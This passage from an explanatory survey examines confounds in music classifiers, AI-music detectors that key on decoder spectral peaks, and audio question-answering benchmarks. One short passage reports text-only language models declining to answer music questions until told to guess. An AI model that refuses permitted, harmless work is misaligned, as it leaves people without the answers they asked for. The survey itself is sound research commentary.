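| Tagtraum (labels from two sources that agree) | 2,964 | 47.9 | 53.0 |

The GTZAN model's score fell by almost 63 points. Its labels matched eight of the broad genres, so always answering "jazz" would score 12.5%. The model scored barely higher because it labelled about 90% of the music in AcousticBrainz as jazz. The Dortmund model labelled 81% of the same music as electronic, although only 6% of its training recordings were electronic. Cross-validation had not revealed either bias.

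A systematic difference between the features from the volunteers' files and those from the training files is a more likely explanation than disagreement about what counts as jazz, since no definition in use covers nine tenths of recorded music. Such a difference would push most recordings across the same decision boundary, as equalisation can.

The last two models did not lose accuracy. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that good labels helped, since experts had made the Allmusic annotations and a musicologist had built the Rosamerica collection. Other factors may also have helped. The Allmusic and Tagtraum models were trained on recordings already in AcousticBrainz, so their training and test features came from the same mixture of files and software. Their training sets also had only one recording per artist, so shared artists could not inflate their cross-validation scores. Tagtraum's labels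 came partly from last.fm, which also supplied the correct answers. The Rosamerica model had none of these advantages and still got more than half of the recordings right, so models do not always fail on unfamiliar files.

### One recording, several submissions

AcousticBrainz often received features for the same recording from several volunteers. *Can't trust the feeling?* (Liem and Mostert, 2020) points out that these repeats make it possible to test the database's classifiers without knowing the correct labels, because a song's mood should not depend on who uploaded its features. Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. They make a change that should not affect a program's output and check whether it does.

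AcousticBrainz's *Accuracies and confusion matrices for default models* reports that the classifier for relaxed music was 93.2% accurate on a collection of 446 tracks, the one for acoustic music 93.0% on 321, and the one for sad music 87.8% on 230. Liem and Mostert examined the classifiers' outputs for 1.8 million submissions.

They first checked whether classifiers with related labels agreed, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The GTZAN and Rosamerica models had a correlation of 0.02 for jazz and −0.07 for rock. The highest correlation between genre labels was only 0.29, for classical in the same two models. These correlations are low partly because a model that labels almost everything jazz has little chance to agree with another. Among the moods, "aggressive" and "not relaxed" had a correlation of 0.59, but "happy" and "not sad" only 0.13. Plenty of music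 is neither happy nor sad, so the second figure is weaker evidence against the mood models.

For the repeats, Liem and Mostert used 941,018 submissions of 299,097 recordings and measured stability in two ways:

- The variance of the classifier's confidence across the submissions of one recording, averaged over all recordings with more weight for those with more submissions.
- The entropy of the labels, H = −Σ P(l) log P(l) / log L, where P(l) is the share of a recording's submissions that received label l, and L is the number of possible labels. H is 0 if all submissions receive the same label and 1 if they are spread evenly over all the labels.

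The variance of a classifier's confidence can be low while the entropy of its labels is high. If a classifier gives two submissions of the same recording a confidence of 0.49 and 0.51 for a male singer, the variance is only 0.0001, but the labels differ and the entropy is 1. Liem and Mostert found this pattern in the classifier for the singer's gender, whose confidence was apparently often close to 0.5.

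A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable, so the researchers also computed the entropy of each classifier's labels over the whole database. The genre classifiers were stable largely because they gave most of the music the same few labels.

### Codecs and software versions

The clearest sign of trouble was that many confidence values fell within very narrow ranges, which real differences between pieces of music would be unlikely to produce. For "relaxed", 485,184 submissions, or 27% of the total, had a confidence between 0.805 and 0.815. For "electronic", 22% lay between 0.972 and 0.982, and for "acoustic", 20% lay between 0.09 and 0.10. "Sad" had a smaller spike containing 4% of submissions.

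To look for a cause, Liem and Mostert compared the submissions in each spike with those outside all four spikes. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when a characteristic has the same distribution in both groups and 1 when the two distributions do not overlap.

| Characteristic | Acoustic | Relaxed | Electronic | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build of the feature extractor | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
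| Bit rate | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Codec | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Length of the recording | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Genre (last.fm labels) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

For the three large spikes, the biggest difference was in the build, the exact version of the software that computed the features. Bit rate and codec came next, and genre hardly differed, so unusual music is unlikely to explain these spikes. For the smaller "sad" spike, the biggest difference was in recording length. The mood classifiers had not changed between submissions, so any effect of the software must have come through the features it passed to them.

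Liem and Mostert acknowledge that these distances cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the codec. For example, one enthusiast may have uploaded thousands of files in the same format with the same build. The repeats would allow a cleaner comparison by measuring how much the confidence changes between two submissions of one recording that differ only in build, or only in codec. Liem and Mostert give only figures pooled over all the repeats and leave controlled tests to later work. Mostert's thesis, *More than a feeling?*, applied similar measures to a combination of AcousticBrainz and Spotify data and again found unexpected patterns.

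The mood classifiers' outputs should not depend on the software version, but neither the spikes nor the repeats can show whether the classifiers rely on cues unrelated to mood. The fault matters either way to people who use the outputs as data. Researchers have drawn conclusions about musical taste and listening habits from large sets of computed descriptions, and they could mistake the effect of a new software version for a change in the music.

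### Dataset identity in pretrained embeddings

Pretrained networks learn from far more recordings than the 446 behind the "relaxed" classifier, so they might not rely on features specific to one collection. Wang, Richard and McFee (2023), in *Transfer Learning and Bias Correction with Pre-trained Audio Embeddings*, tested three such networks on recognizing the ten instruments found in both the IRMAS and OpenMIC datasets. For each instrument, they trained a linear classifier on the embeddings from one dataset and tested it on both.

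Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random clip with the instrument than to a random clip without it. Guessing gives 50%. The averages over the ten instruments were:

| Embedding | IRMAS, trained on IRMAS | IRMAS, trained on OpenMIC | OpenMIC, trained on OpenMIC | OpenMIC, trained on IRMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | 91.6 | 82.8 | 88.0 | 83.8 |
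| OpenL3 | 93.3 | 80.6 | 87.2 | 80.1 |
| YAMNet | 94.7 | 85.0 | 89.7 | 85.5 |

All three embeddings did worse across datasets, and OpenL3 lost the most, 12.7 points on IRMAS and 7.0 on OpenMIC. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenL3 was trained without labels, by matching sounds with video, and so was not trained to ignore differences between recordings of the same instrument. The other two were trained to recognise labelled sounds, and YAMNet's labels covered most of the instruments in the test.

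Performance dropped especially sharply for the organ. In IRMAS, organs occur only in pop, rock, jazz and blues, so most are probably electric. Classical recordings dominate OpenMIC, and these are more likely to feature a pipe organ. A classifier trained on one dataset may therefore have learned a different instrument from the one labelled "organ" in the other. The drop would then come from the label rather than from microphones or codecs.

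To measure how far a classifier depends on the dataset, Wang and colleagues treated each embedding as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the direction w along which the points from the two datasets separate best, relative to their spread. The instrument classifier has a direction too, v, along which its score rises fastest. The cosine of the angle between them is

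c = (w · v) / (|w| |v|).

If c is 0, moving a point along w does not change the instrument score, while if c is close to 1 or −1, the classifier relies on nearly the same direction that separates the datasets. On average, VGGish had the largest values of c and YAMNet the smallest. But OpenL3 lost more performance than VGGish in the cross-dataset tests, so the angle does not fully explain the losses.

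Later studies found similar traces with newer networks. Ching and Widmer (2025), in *A Study on the Data Distribution Gap in Music Emotion Recognition*, compared five datasets in which people had rated how positive and how intense the emotion in each recording was. They trained a small network on embeddings from Jukebox and measured its predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average rating, and negative for anything worse. A model trained and tested on PMEmo, a collection of pop hits, scored 0.61. The same model scored −0.45 on the more varied DEAM collection and −0.62 on each of two classical piano collections. Part of this drop could come from the ratings, which the five groups of researchers had collected on different scales and by different methods.

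The embeddings also formed a separate cluster for each dataset, except for two datasets that share recordings. Pop and Bach would be expected to separate because their styles differ. However, style canneasily explain why, by one of Ching and Widmer's measures, the Bach recordings in one piano collection were much closer to the varied popular music of EmoMusic (0.37) than to the other piano collection, WCMED (1.59). Data preparation might explain it, since Ching and Widmer used 25 seconds of each recording and padded anything shorter. All of WCMED's excerpts needed padding because they last 8 to 20 seconds, while EmoMusic's 45-second clips needed none. Researchers can therefore add a cue that identifies a collection when they prepare its recordings.

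Embeddings can even reveal which recording an excerpt came from. *Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings* (2026) describes a test on underwater recordings of ships. The excerpts of background noise came from three recordings, and their embeddings formed three groups. Other pretrained networks gave the same result. If music embeddings do the same, excerpts from one track could be easy to match for reasons unrelated to genre or mood. A split into training and test sets should at least keep those excerpts in the same set, as an artist filter does.

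### Projecting out a direction

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the dataset's identity from the embeddings. If w has length 1, the corrected version of an embedding x is

x′ = (I − wwᵀ) x = x − (w · x) w,

where I is the identity matrix. The formula measures how far x lies along w and subtracts that part. For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). Then w · x = 2, and x′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The corrected point has no component along w, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Two recordings that differ only along w become identical, and no classifier trained on the corrected embeddings can tell them apart.

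The effect on instrument recognition was small. In the basic version, the largest gain across datasets was 0.18 points. Wang and colleagues then computed a separate w for each instrument, and in some versions also removed one direction for each genre. These changes raised the largest gain to 0.50 points. YAMNet hardly changed in any of these versions.

A nonlinear version of the correction gained more. It first expands each embedding into a longer list of numbers so that the classifier's boundary can curve. With a classifier trained on IRMAS, this raised OpenL3's AUC on OpenMIC by 1.66 points. But the expansion alone accounted for 1.11 of those points, so the correction recovered only about half a point of the 7-point loss it was meant to repair. When the classifier was trained on OpenMIC and tested on IRMAS, the expanded OpenL3 embeddings did worse than the originals, with or without the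 correction.

The small gains have several possible explanations. For most instruments, there were fewer training clips than values in an OpenL3 embedding, which makes any estimated direction unreliable. The averages of the two datasets can also still differ after the projection, because LDA takes the spread of the points into account and w is therefore generally not the line that joins those averages. Finally, a projection cannot fix a mismatch in the labels. IRMAS names only the main instrument in each clip, while OpenMIC is meant to cover all the instruments playing.

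Researchers can apply the correction without identifying the cause of the difference, whether codec, loudness or microphone, but they need two sets of recordings that ought to be interchangeable for the task. The correction can remove only what differs between those sets. Suppose that in both datasets the violins play in reverberant halls and the guitars in dry studios. Reverberation would help a classifier tell the instruments apart, but the correction would not remove it because it does not distinguish one dataset from the other. The correction can also remove too much. If one dataset has mostly pipe organs and the other mostly electric ones, the direction between the datasets may contain information that a user needs. Wang and colleagues therefore warn researchers to question which groups they treat as equivalent.

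Even a fully known cause can be hard to remove. In *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pre-trained Audio Embeddings to Common Effects*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered IRMAS clips by controlled amounts. They changed the volume, cut the high frequencies, added reverberation, or added distortion by reducing the number of bits per sample. They then computed embeddings of the clips with three networks, OpenL3, PANNs and CLAP. For almost every combination of network and effect, they found one direction along which the embeddings moved steadily as the effect got stronger.

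Projecting out that direction had almost no effect on instrument recognition in most cases. Other ways of choosing the direction typically changed the AUC by 0.3 to 1 point, sometimes for the worse, and the classifiers remained sensitive to the effects. Deng and colleagues found that each clip's embedding also moved in directions of its own, so removing a shared direction removes only part of the change.

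Ching and Widmer kept the embeddings unchanged but added chroma features, which record how strongly each of the twelve notes of the scale sounds, and trained on several datasets together. Of the features they tried, only chroma did not cluster by dataset. On its own, chroma predicted emotion poorly, with an R² of 0.26 within EmoMusic compared with 0.67 for Jukebox. Combined with the varied training data, it substantially improved predictions on unfamiliar datasets. This approach doesn't require knowing the confound, but it helps only if the confound varies among the training datasets.

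### Music made by known rules

In *The Kiki-Bouba Challenge* (2014), Sturm and Collins proposed that researchers write programs to compose music, rather than collect music and search it for confounds, so that they know exactly what distinguishes the labels. The two labels, Kiki and Bouba, come from psychology, where they name a spiky shape and a rounded one. Kiki pieces are fast, with accelerating passages, free rhythms, bright percussive sounds and little reverberation. Bouba pieces are slow, steady chorales with few chords, soft attacks and a lot of reverberation. The programs can produce about an hour of music per minute, free of copyright and with labels that cannot be wrong.

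The challenge has four tasks:

1. Discover, without labels, that the music falls into two categories, and what distinguishes them.
2. Learn from labelled examples to identify a recording as Kiki, Bouba or neither.
3. Find similar content in real music, such as the slow, plodding rhythm of a jazz funeral for Bouba.
4. Compose new pieces in either style by rules that make musical sense.

Sturm and Collins showed that a program can get labels right by a trivial method even when the labels are perfect. They counted how often the sound wave crosses zero in each short window and gave the mean and variance of these counts to a nearest-neighbour classifier. After training on 500 recordings, the classifier labelled another 500 without error. They still call this an "unacceptable solution", because people do not describe music by zero crossings.

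That reason is open to dispute. Bright sounds have more zero crossings, and brightness is part of how the rules define Kiki, so the classifier may be using a relevant property, though only one of many. A stronger reason is that the second task includes the answer "neither". The classifier has labels only for Kiki and Bouba, so it would have to call a rock song one or the other, and the test contained no music outside those two categories.

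Sturm and Collins expected readers to object that artificial music has little to do with real music. They reply that people with musical training wrote its rules, and they agree that a finished Kiki-Bouba classifier would probably be useless for real genres. They want to be able to build systems that use the right cues. If a method cannot do this with two sharply defined styles, they see no reason to expect it to work on genres that nobody can define. The argument is sound for methods that fail the challenge, but success would be little evidence that a method can handle differences in codecs, software versions or ambiguous labels, which the challenge removes by design.

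Known rules are most useful for experiments that change one property at a time. In the original version, tempo, brightness, harmony and reverberation all change together between the two styles, so each can serve as a cue for the others. A researcher could generate Kiki pieces with Bouba's reverberation, or Bouba pieces at Kiki's speed, and see which property a classifier relies on. Sturm and Collins's code can already produce hybrids of the two styles, called Bouki and Kiba, but they suggest using these to make the challenge harder, not to test for confounds. When they published the challenge, they had not found an acceptable solution to any of the four tasks.

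## Detectors of AI-generated music that rely on decoder artefacts

A mood classifier that responds to a file's compression relies on a cue unrelated to mood. Detecting AI-generated music, however, means determining how a recording was made, and traces of processing may be good evidence of that, although listeners would not call them musical.

Programs such as Suno and Udio produce whole songs from a typed description. In many of these programs, one network composes the song as a compressed sequence of codes, and another, the decoder, turns the codes into sound. The decoder often belongs to a neural codec, a pair of networks that learn to compress recordings and rebuild them.

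### The same song with and without a decoder

In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), researchers at the streaming service Deezer, set out to detect the decoder and ignore the composition. They knew that an ordinary dataset could produce a Clever Hans effect. If the human tracks were mostly classical and the generated ones mostly rap and pop, a classifier could succeed by recognising classical music. It could also rely on file format, since the generator Riffusion exported all its songs as MP3s at a single bit rate.

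They therefore built a dataset in which every human track has its own artificial counterparts:

1. Take 25,000 tracks in 16 genres from FMA, a public archive.
2. Compress each track and rebuild it in nine ways. Six use the neural codecs Encodec and DAC at three bit rates each, one uses the decoder of a generator called Musika, and two use GriffinMel, a method that rebuilds sound from a simplified spectrum.
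3. Store every rebuilt version at the bit rate of the original.
4. Train a network to tell originals from rebuilt versions, and keep all versions of a song on the same side of the split.

None of the 250,000 tracks was composed by a machine. The two classes contain the same melodies, words, performers and genres, so the network can't use any of these to tell the classes apart. Its accuracy was still 99.8% on the spectrum of 0.8-second snippets and 95.2% on the raw waveform.

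The classes may still have differed in their MP3 compression. The originals were already MP3s, so the rebuilt versions had apparently been compressed twice and the originals only once. This is unlikely to explain the score, because when the researchers trained the network on one decoder and tested it on an unrelated one, it detected almost none of the rebuilt tracks. A network that relied on the second compression should have detected them all.

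They also tested the network on 50 songs that MusicGen had generated from text, and it detected 99.9% of 2,500 snippets. MusicGen uses Encodec, a decoder already used in the network's training, but the songs themselves were new to the network. The test contained no human tracks, so it measured missed detections but not false alarms. The result is still good evidence that a network trained only on human music can learn to detect generated music.

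### Altered recordings and unfamiliar decoders

An early version of the paper was titled *Detecting music deepfakes is easy but actually hard* (2024), and the difficulty appeared in the remaining tests. Afchar and colleagues altered the test recordings in eight ways that are common when people edit or export a file. Two of the alterations left the accuracy near 97%, one lowered it to 89%, and the other five lowered it to between 58% and 74%.

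Those last figures make the detector look better than it was, because human tracks count for half of the score and the network still labelled more than 99% of them correctly. Labelling every track as human would score 50%. Two of the alterations produced an accuracy of 66.6%, which means that the network detected only about a third of the rebuilt tracks.

When the audio's frequencies were shifted, the network detected only about 1% to 3% of the tracks rebuilt with Encodec or DAC, but over 96% of those rebuilt with Musika or GriffinMel. It had probably learned to rely on artefacts at fixed frequencies for the first two decoders and on something else for the others.

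Afchar and colleagues infer that the network detects the marks of decoders it was trained on and classifies everything else as human-made. This would also explain why a network trained on Encodec at one bit rate usually detected Encodec at other bit rates, but not an unrelated decoder. *MusicDET* (2026), which reused the paired design with another detection method, found that training on Encodec was enough to detect GriffinMel, a different family of decoder, but not the reverse.

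Further training on altered recordings, or on a new decoder, restored the accuracy. The researchers did not treat this as a solution, because the training will always miss some alteration or generator. They compared a detector to antivirus software, which needs regular updates.

### Why a decoder leaves peaks in the spectrum

The same three researchers and Kamil Akesbi explained one source of these marks in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025). A decoder receives far fewer values per second than a recording has samples, so some of its layers must lengthen the signal. A common type, called a deconvolution or transposed convolution, inserts zeros between the values, then applies a short filter with learned weights to fill the gaps. A layer that lengthens the signal by a factor of k, called the stride, inserts k − 1 zeros after each value.

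Suppose the input is 3, 3, 3, 3, … at 1,000 values a second, and the stride is 2. Inserting the zeros gives

3, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, …

at 2,000 values a second. This is the sum of a constant, 1.5, and an alternating signal:

1.5, −1.5, 1.5, −1.5, …

The alternating signal repeats every two values, or 1,000 times a second, so the layer has added a 1,000 Hz tone that was not in the input.

The filter can remove the tone completely only if training makes its two weights exactly equal. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 average each value with the one before it, which gives a constant 1.5 with no tone. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the output is 2.1, 0.9, 2.1, 0.9, …, which still contains the tone at 40% of its original strength.

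In general, inserting zeros into a signal with f values a second makes its spectrum repeat every f Hz. A peak at 0 Hz, which represents the constant part of the signal, therefore reappears at

n × f, for n = 0, 1, 2, …, ⌊k/2⌋,

where ⌊k/2⌋ is k/2 rounded down. The list stops there because a signal with k × f values a second can only contain frequencies up to half that number. A stride of 8 gives five peaks, counting the one at 0 Hz. The constant part tends to be large inside a network, because many layers add a fixed offset or replace negative values with zero.

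Each further layer copies the peaks that the earlier ones made. Encodec has four such layers, with strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which together make the signal 8 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 320 times longer. The number of peaks is

⌊320/2⌋ + 1 = 161.

If the output has 48,000 samples a second, the peaks lie 48,000/320 = 150 Hz apart, from 0 to 24,000 Hz.

This calculation does not use the music the decoder was trained on. But it covers only simple chains of layers and does not prove that the peaks remain after the other operations in a real decoder. To check this, the researchers trained DAC four times, twice on one music collection with different random starting weights and once on each of two others. The peaks appeared at the same frequencies every time, with slightly different heights.

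*Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (2020) had already described this effect, in which tones appear at the sampling rate divided by the lengthening factor. One of the four reviewers of *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* recommended rejection, partly because the effect was already known, while the other three were enthusiastic. In the summary of the reviews, the researchers were asked to make clear that their new contribution was using the effect to detect AI-generated music.

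### A detector with one weight per frequency

If the peaks are always in the same places, a detector hardly needs a deep network. The one that the Deezer team built works as follows:

1. Average the spectrum over the track. Notes come and go, so they blur together, while the decoder's peaks stay where they are.
2. Subtract the local minima of the averaged spectrum, which leaves only the narrow peaks.
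3. Keep the range from 5 to 16 kHz, where there is little melody.
4. Multiply the value at each frequency by a learned weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability.

On the paired dataset, this detector recognised 99.87% of the human tracks and between 99.68% and 99.97% of the tracks from each of three decoders. The researchers then tested it on songs from Suno and Udio, and compared its results with those published for SpecTTTra, a network with about 2,000 times as many weights. The table gives the percentage of tracks each detector labelled correctly.

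| Tracks | Version used in training | Simple detector | SpecTTTra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 99.97 | 99 |
| Suno v3.5 | yes | 100.00 | 100 |
| Suno v3 | no | 100.00 | 96 |
| Suno v2 | no | 99.90 | 78 |
| Udio 130 | yes | 100.00 | 100 |
| Udio 32 | no | 39.83 | 96 |

The researchers suspect that Udio changed its decoder between versions, which would explain why the detector failed on Udio 32. SpecTTTra caught 96% of the same songs, so it must have used some other cue.

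The perfect score on Udio 130 is harder to interpret. The weights that the detector learned for Suno show clear peaks, but those for Udio do not, so the theory does not explain how it recognised Udio's songs. This experiment also did not use the paired design. The Udio songs came from SONICS, a dataset that could not include its human recordings for copyright reasons, so the researchers substituted tracks from FMA and converted them to the same sampling rate. The detector may have relied on a trace of Udio's decoder that nobody has described, or on a difference between the two collections.

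### Human recordings from another archive

Outsiders cannot pass human recordings through the decoder of a closed commercial generator, so most benchmarks compare its songs with human music from other sources. A classifier can then separate the two classes by the recordings' age, format or sampling rate. In *The AI music arms race*, Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues (2025) studied 10,000 tracks from the Million Song Dataset, which dates from 2011, and 20,000 generated tracks. They found that changing the sampling rate was enough to fool a commercial detector.

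Changing the sampling rate does not affect who or what composed the music, so the detector was relying on technical properties of the sound. The change may have destroyed a genuine trace of the decoder or removed a confound. Cros Vila and colleagues call for more care in designing experiments and defining "AI music".

*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that addresses part of this weakness. It places the peaks on a logarithmic frequency scale, where multiplying all the frequencies by one factor only shifts the pattern. Rhythm features that ignore tempo use the same principle. The detector slides a learned template along the spectrum and finds the best match, whose position gives the factor. Dugelay and colleagues report near-perfect detection even when the frequencies have been scaled in this way.

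But their human and generated tracks again come from different collections. The SONICS songs have a sampling rate of 16 kHz and therefore contain nothing above 8 kHz, unlike most human recordings. Dugelay and colleagues used only the range from 1 to 7 kHz for these songs, which removes the most obvious difference but not every trace of how the collections were prepared.

Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) report the most informative independent test so far in *MUSEBENCH*. They collected 19,903 human tracks from YouTube and the music site Jamendo, and used ten generators to make music in matching styles so that detectors could not rely on genre. Five networks that work on spectrograms scored between 99.5% and 99.8%, averaged over the two classes. Deezer's simple method scored 97.6%.

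Liu and colleagues then ran the trained detectors on 8,672 tracks uploaded to FMA before 2010, long before such generators existed. Deezer's method correctly labelled 94.4% of them as human. The best of the five networks labelled 79.8% correctly and the other four less than 60%, so networks with almost perfect scores labelled more than 40% of these human recordings as machine-made. They had probably learned, at least in part, what distinguished the benchmark's own human files from its generated ones. They may instead have used genuine decoder traces but responded unpredictably to recordings unlike their training data.

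Deezer's method did well partly because it is conservative about labelling tracks as generated. It missed many generated songs when Liu and colleagues left the generator that made them out of its training data, and it missed 93.6% of the generated tracks after one alteration that disturbs the spacing of the peaks. The two commercial detectors they tested did worse than Deezer's method on the unaltered recordings. Ircam Amplify missed 28.9% of the generated tracks, and Resemble AI, which is mainly a speech detector, labelled 70.8% of the human tracks as generated.

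Benchmarks for this task can also have the same faults as GTZAN. *ArtifactBench* (2026) found three incompatible versions of one benchmark's file list, and warns that test files may be missing or overlap with a detector's public training data. To compare four public detectors fairly, it used one fixed set of 828 tracks and kept related files in the same part of the split.

### Whether such a detector is a horse

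Whether such a detector is a "horse", a system that relies on cues irrelevant to its task, depends on the task. If the task is to detect whether a particular decoder produced the audio, the peaks are relevant, because the decoder causes them and their positions can be predicted from its design. They are relevant to that task as the landmarks that Shazam matches are relevant to identifying a recording.

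The peaks are a confound if the goal is to detect whether a machine composed the music. People made all the music in the Deezer team's dataset, yet the network labelled nearly all the rebuilt tracks as artificial. A detector that relies on the peaks could also miss a machine-written song that a band played into a microphone, because the recording would not have them. In current datasets, generated songs pass through a decoder and few human ones do, so accuracy on those datasets cannot show whether a detector responds to machine composition or to decoder use.

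Music made by people could easily contain decoder artefacts too. Neural codecs are compression programs, and a phone company or streaming service could use one for ordinary recordings. *Upsampling layers for music source separation* (2021) describes the same artefacts in networks that split a recording into instruments. A producer who uses such a network to isolate a singer's voice might leave peaks in a song made by people, though they may be too weak to trigger a detector.

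Researchers have seen signs of this problem in detectors of fake speech. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that training on speech reconstructed by codecs leads detectors to associate codec artefacts with "fake". According to the paper, this is consistent with a greater risk of labelling genuine speech as fake when it has only been compressed.

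Some studies build the same assumption into their labels. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) estimates the share of AI-generated material in a mix, but the "AI" parts in its experiments are recordings rebuilt by Encodec. The estimate therefore measures how much of the sound passed through a codec rather than how much of the music a machine wrote. The paper acknowledges this limitation, and the method is a sensible way to study the artefacts under controlled conditions. Afchar and colleagues similarly warn against reading their network's probability as a percentage of AI content.

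A detector of machine composition would need cues in the music itself, which *Beyond Artifacts* (2026) aims to find. Liu and colleagues list candidates such as piano passages with more than ten simultaneous notes, guitar phrases beyond the range of the fretboard, and wind parts that leave no time to breathe. These cues are closer to composition than spectral peaks are, but people also write unplayable parts on computers. Liu and colleagues give examples but do not measure how well the cues separate AI-generated music from human-made music. Better generators may also stop making these mistakes.

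### Use by streaming services

A streaming service needs to decide which uploads to label and which to keep out of its recommendations. Much of the problem is fraud. According to MacRumors' *Deezer Launches AI Music Detector for Apple Music, Spotify, and More* (2026), Deezer estimates that up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated music in 2025 were fraudulent. A trace of the decoder helps identify songs that someone has generated in bulk and uploaded unchanged. But fraudsters have a reason to remove this cue, unlike sellers of ballroom music, who have no reason to disguise its tempo.

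Deezer's head of research told TechRadar that he thought the company had deployed its first detector in September 2023, and that "plain signal processing" could find the artefacts of most generators. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports for the company that Deezer had excluded more than 42 million tracks from its recommendations by October 2026. Deezer also planned a setting that would let users remove AI-generated music from their searches. It offers a free tool that checks playlists from 20 services, while Apple Music relies on optional labels from artists and record companies.

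Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, writes that 74% of streaming users think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music, while Deezer's internal data indicate that 57% of people have some in theirs. The 57% figure presumably depends on the detector, so the detector's errors would affect it.

Even a small error rate matters at the scale of Deezer's new uploads. BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* gives Deezer's figure for July 2026 as 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new uploads, which leaves somewhat fewer than 90,000 others. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.13% of these, as the simple method did on the paired dataset, would flag up to about 117 human tracks a day. At the 5.6% that Liu and colleagues measured on the older FMA recordings, it would flag up to about 5,000. Neither rate is that of Deezer's deployed tool. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues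 (2025) note on the code page for *AI-Music Detection* that the deployed tool has additional layers and can give significantly different results.

Musicians who dispute an "AI-generated" label need to know what evidence it is based on. If the detector relies on peaks, a reviewer can check whether the peaks are present and whether their spacing fits a known decoder. The reviewer would then have to find out what caused them, because the musician may have used a neural network only to compress or clean up a recording of their own performance.

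## Music question answering without listening

The systems described so far receive only a recording, so any misleading cue must be in the sound. An audio language model also receives a written question, and the text can reveal the answer. These models combine a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, with a second network that turns the recording into embeddings. The language model processes the embeddings together with the words of the question, which can be about anything from the instruments to the mood of a song.

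Free-text answers are hard to mark automatically because there are many good ways to describe a piece of music. Researchers therefore mostly use multiple-choice questions. The model gets a recording, a question and usually four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

### How a question can give itself away

Here is a made-up example: "What carries the melody in this lively Irish reel?"

- (A) Fiddle
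- (B) Church organ
- (C) Fast tempo
- (D) Nostalgia

A tempo or a feeling can't carry a melody, so the wording alone rules out C and D. Anyone who knows that reels are often played on the fiddle and rarely on the church organ will pick A without listening, and will usually be right.

Guessing is harder when the wrong answers also fit the question. If the alternatives to the fiddle are a flute, a tin whistle and an accordion, all common in Irish music, every option is plausible. The word "reel" may still make the fiddle the best guess if the fiddle is the most common of the four.

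Answers can also leak in less obvious ways. In *Voices of Civilizations* (2026), a test on music from around the world, the questions are normally written in the song's language. Models given only noise still beat chance at naming that language, apparently because they could identify it from the question. In *MUB* (2026), Liu and Tao describe a draft test with 500 recordings, 492 of which are in 4/4 time. Always answering "4/4" scores 98.4%, while a simple program that analyses the sound scores 36.6%. They have not yet tested any language models on it.

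### MuChoMusic

Weck, Manco and colleagues (2024), in *MuChoMusic*, built what became the leading test of this kind, with 1,187 questions about 644 recordings. They started from descriptions that people had written of the recordings, and used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to turn these into questions. Each has one right answer and three wrong ones:

- one that relates to the question but is false of the recording;
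- one that is true of the recording but does not answer the question;
- one that is false of the recording and irrelevant to the question.

The researchers then recruited 222 people online to listen to the clips and mark every option that correctly answered the question. They dropped a question if fewer than half of the responses included the intended answer, or if more than half accepted one of the others. This left 1,187 of the 2,091 generated questions. The check makes it likely that a listener can find the right answer, but it can't show whether someone could also find it without listening, because every participant had heard the clip.

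Qwen-Audio got 51.4% of the questions right, M2UGen 42.9%, SALMONN 41.8%, MuLLaMa 32.4% and MusiLingo 21.1%. MusiLingo scored below chance partly because more than a quarter of its outputs did not match any of the options.

When Weck and colleagues offered only one wrong answer at a time, the models did worst when that answer related to the question. The other two kinds of wrong answer don't relate to it, so a reader can rule them out without the recording. The researchers then replaced each recording with either noise or a random track from the dataset, and only SALMONN and Qwen-Audio did significantly worse. Of the other three models, M2UGen's result is the most informative, because its score was far enough above chance that it could have fallen. MusiLingo's score was barely above chance to begin with, so we can't tell much from its result about whether it uses the sound.

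### Scores of models that cannot hear

In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested 11 text-only language models on MuChoMusic. With the standard instructions, the models often declined to answer because they could not hear the music, so the researchers told them to guess. Eight scored above 50%, and the best reached 56.4%, five points more than Qwen-Audio scored with the recordings. Two of the eight were about as large as the audio models, so size does not explain the result. OpenMU, an audio model built by further training Llama 3 8B, scored lower than the original Llama 3 8B did without the sound.

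One of the questions was "Which instrument initiates the piece?" In its written reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B ruled out "Rueful tune" because it is not an instrument, then chose the acoustic guitar, the correct answer, because many songs start with one. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but the method would clearly work.

Text-only tests can also make a benchmark look better than it is. *Jamendo-MT-QA* (2026), which asks models to compare two tracks, reports that GPT-4o-mini scored 12.9% when given only the genre, speed and singer's gender, compared with 34.3% for random answers. The paper takes this as confirmation that the questions require real musical understanding, but the model got only 16.3% of the yes-or-no questions right, far below what guessing would give. It may often have declined to answer, as the models did before Zang and colleagues told them to guess.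 A fair text-only test has to require an answer to every question.

### Writing better wrong answers

To measure how much a question needs the recording, Zang and colleagues defined a "perceptual index", or PI. A text-only model gives each option a probability, and the index is the share that goes to the wrong ones:

PI = P(wrong options) / P(all options).

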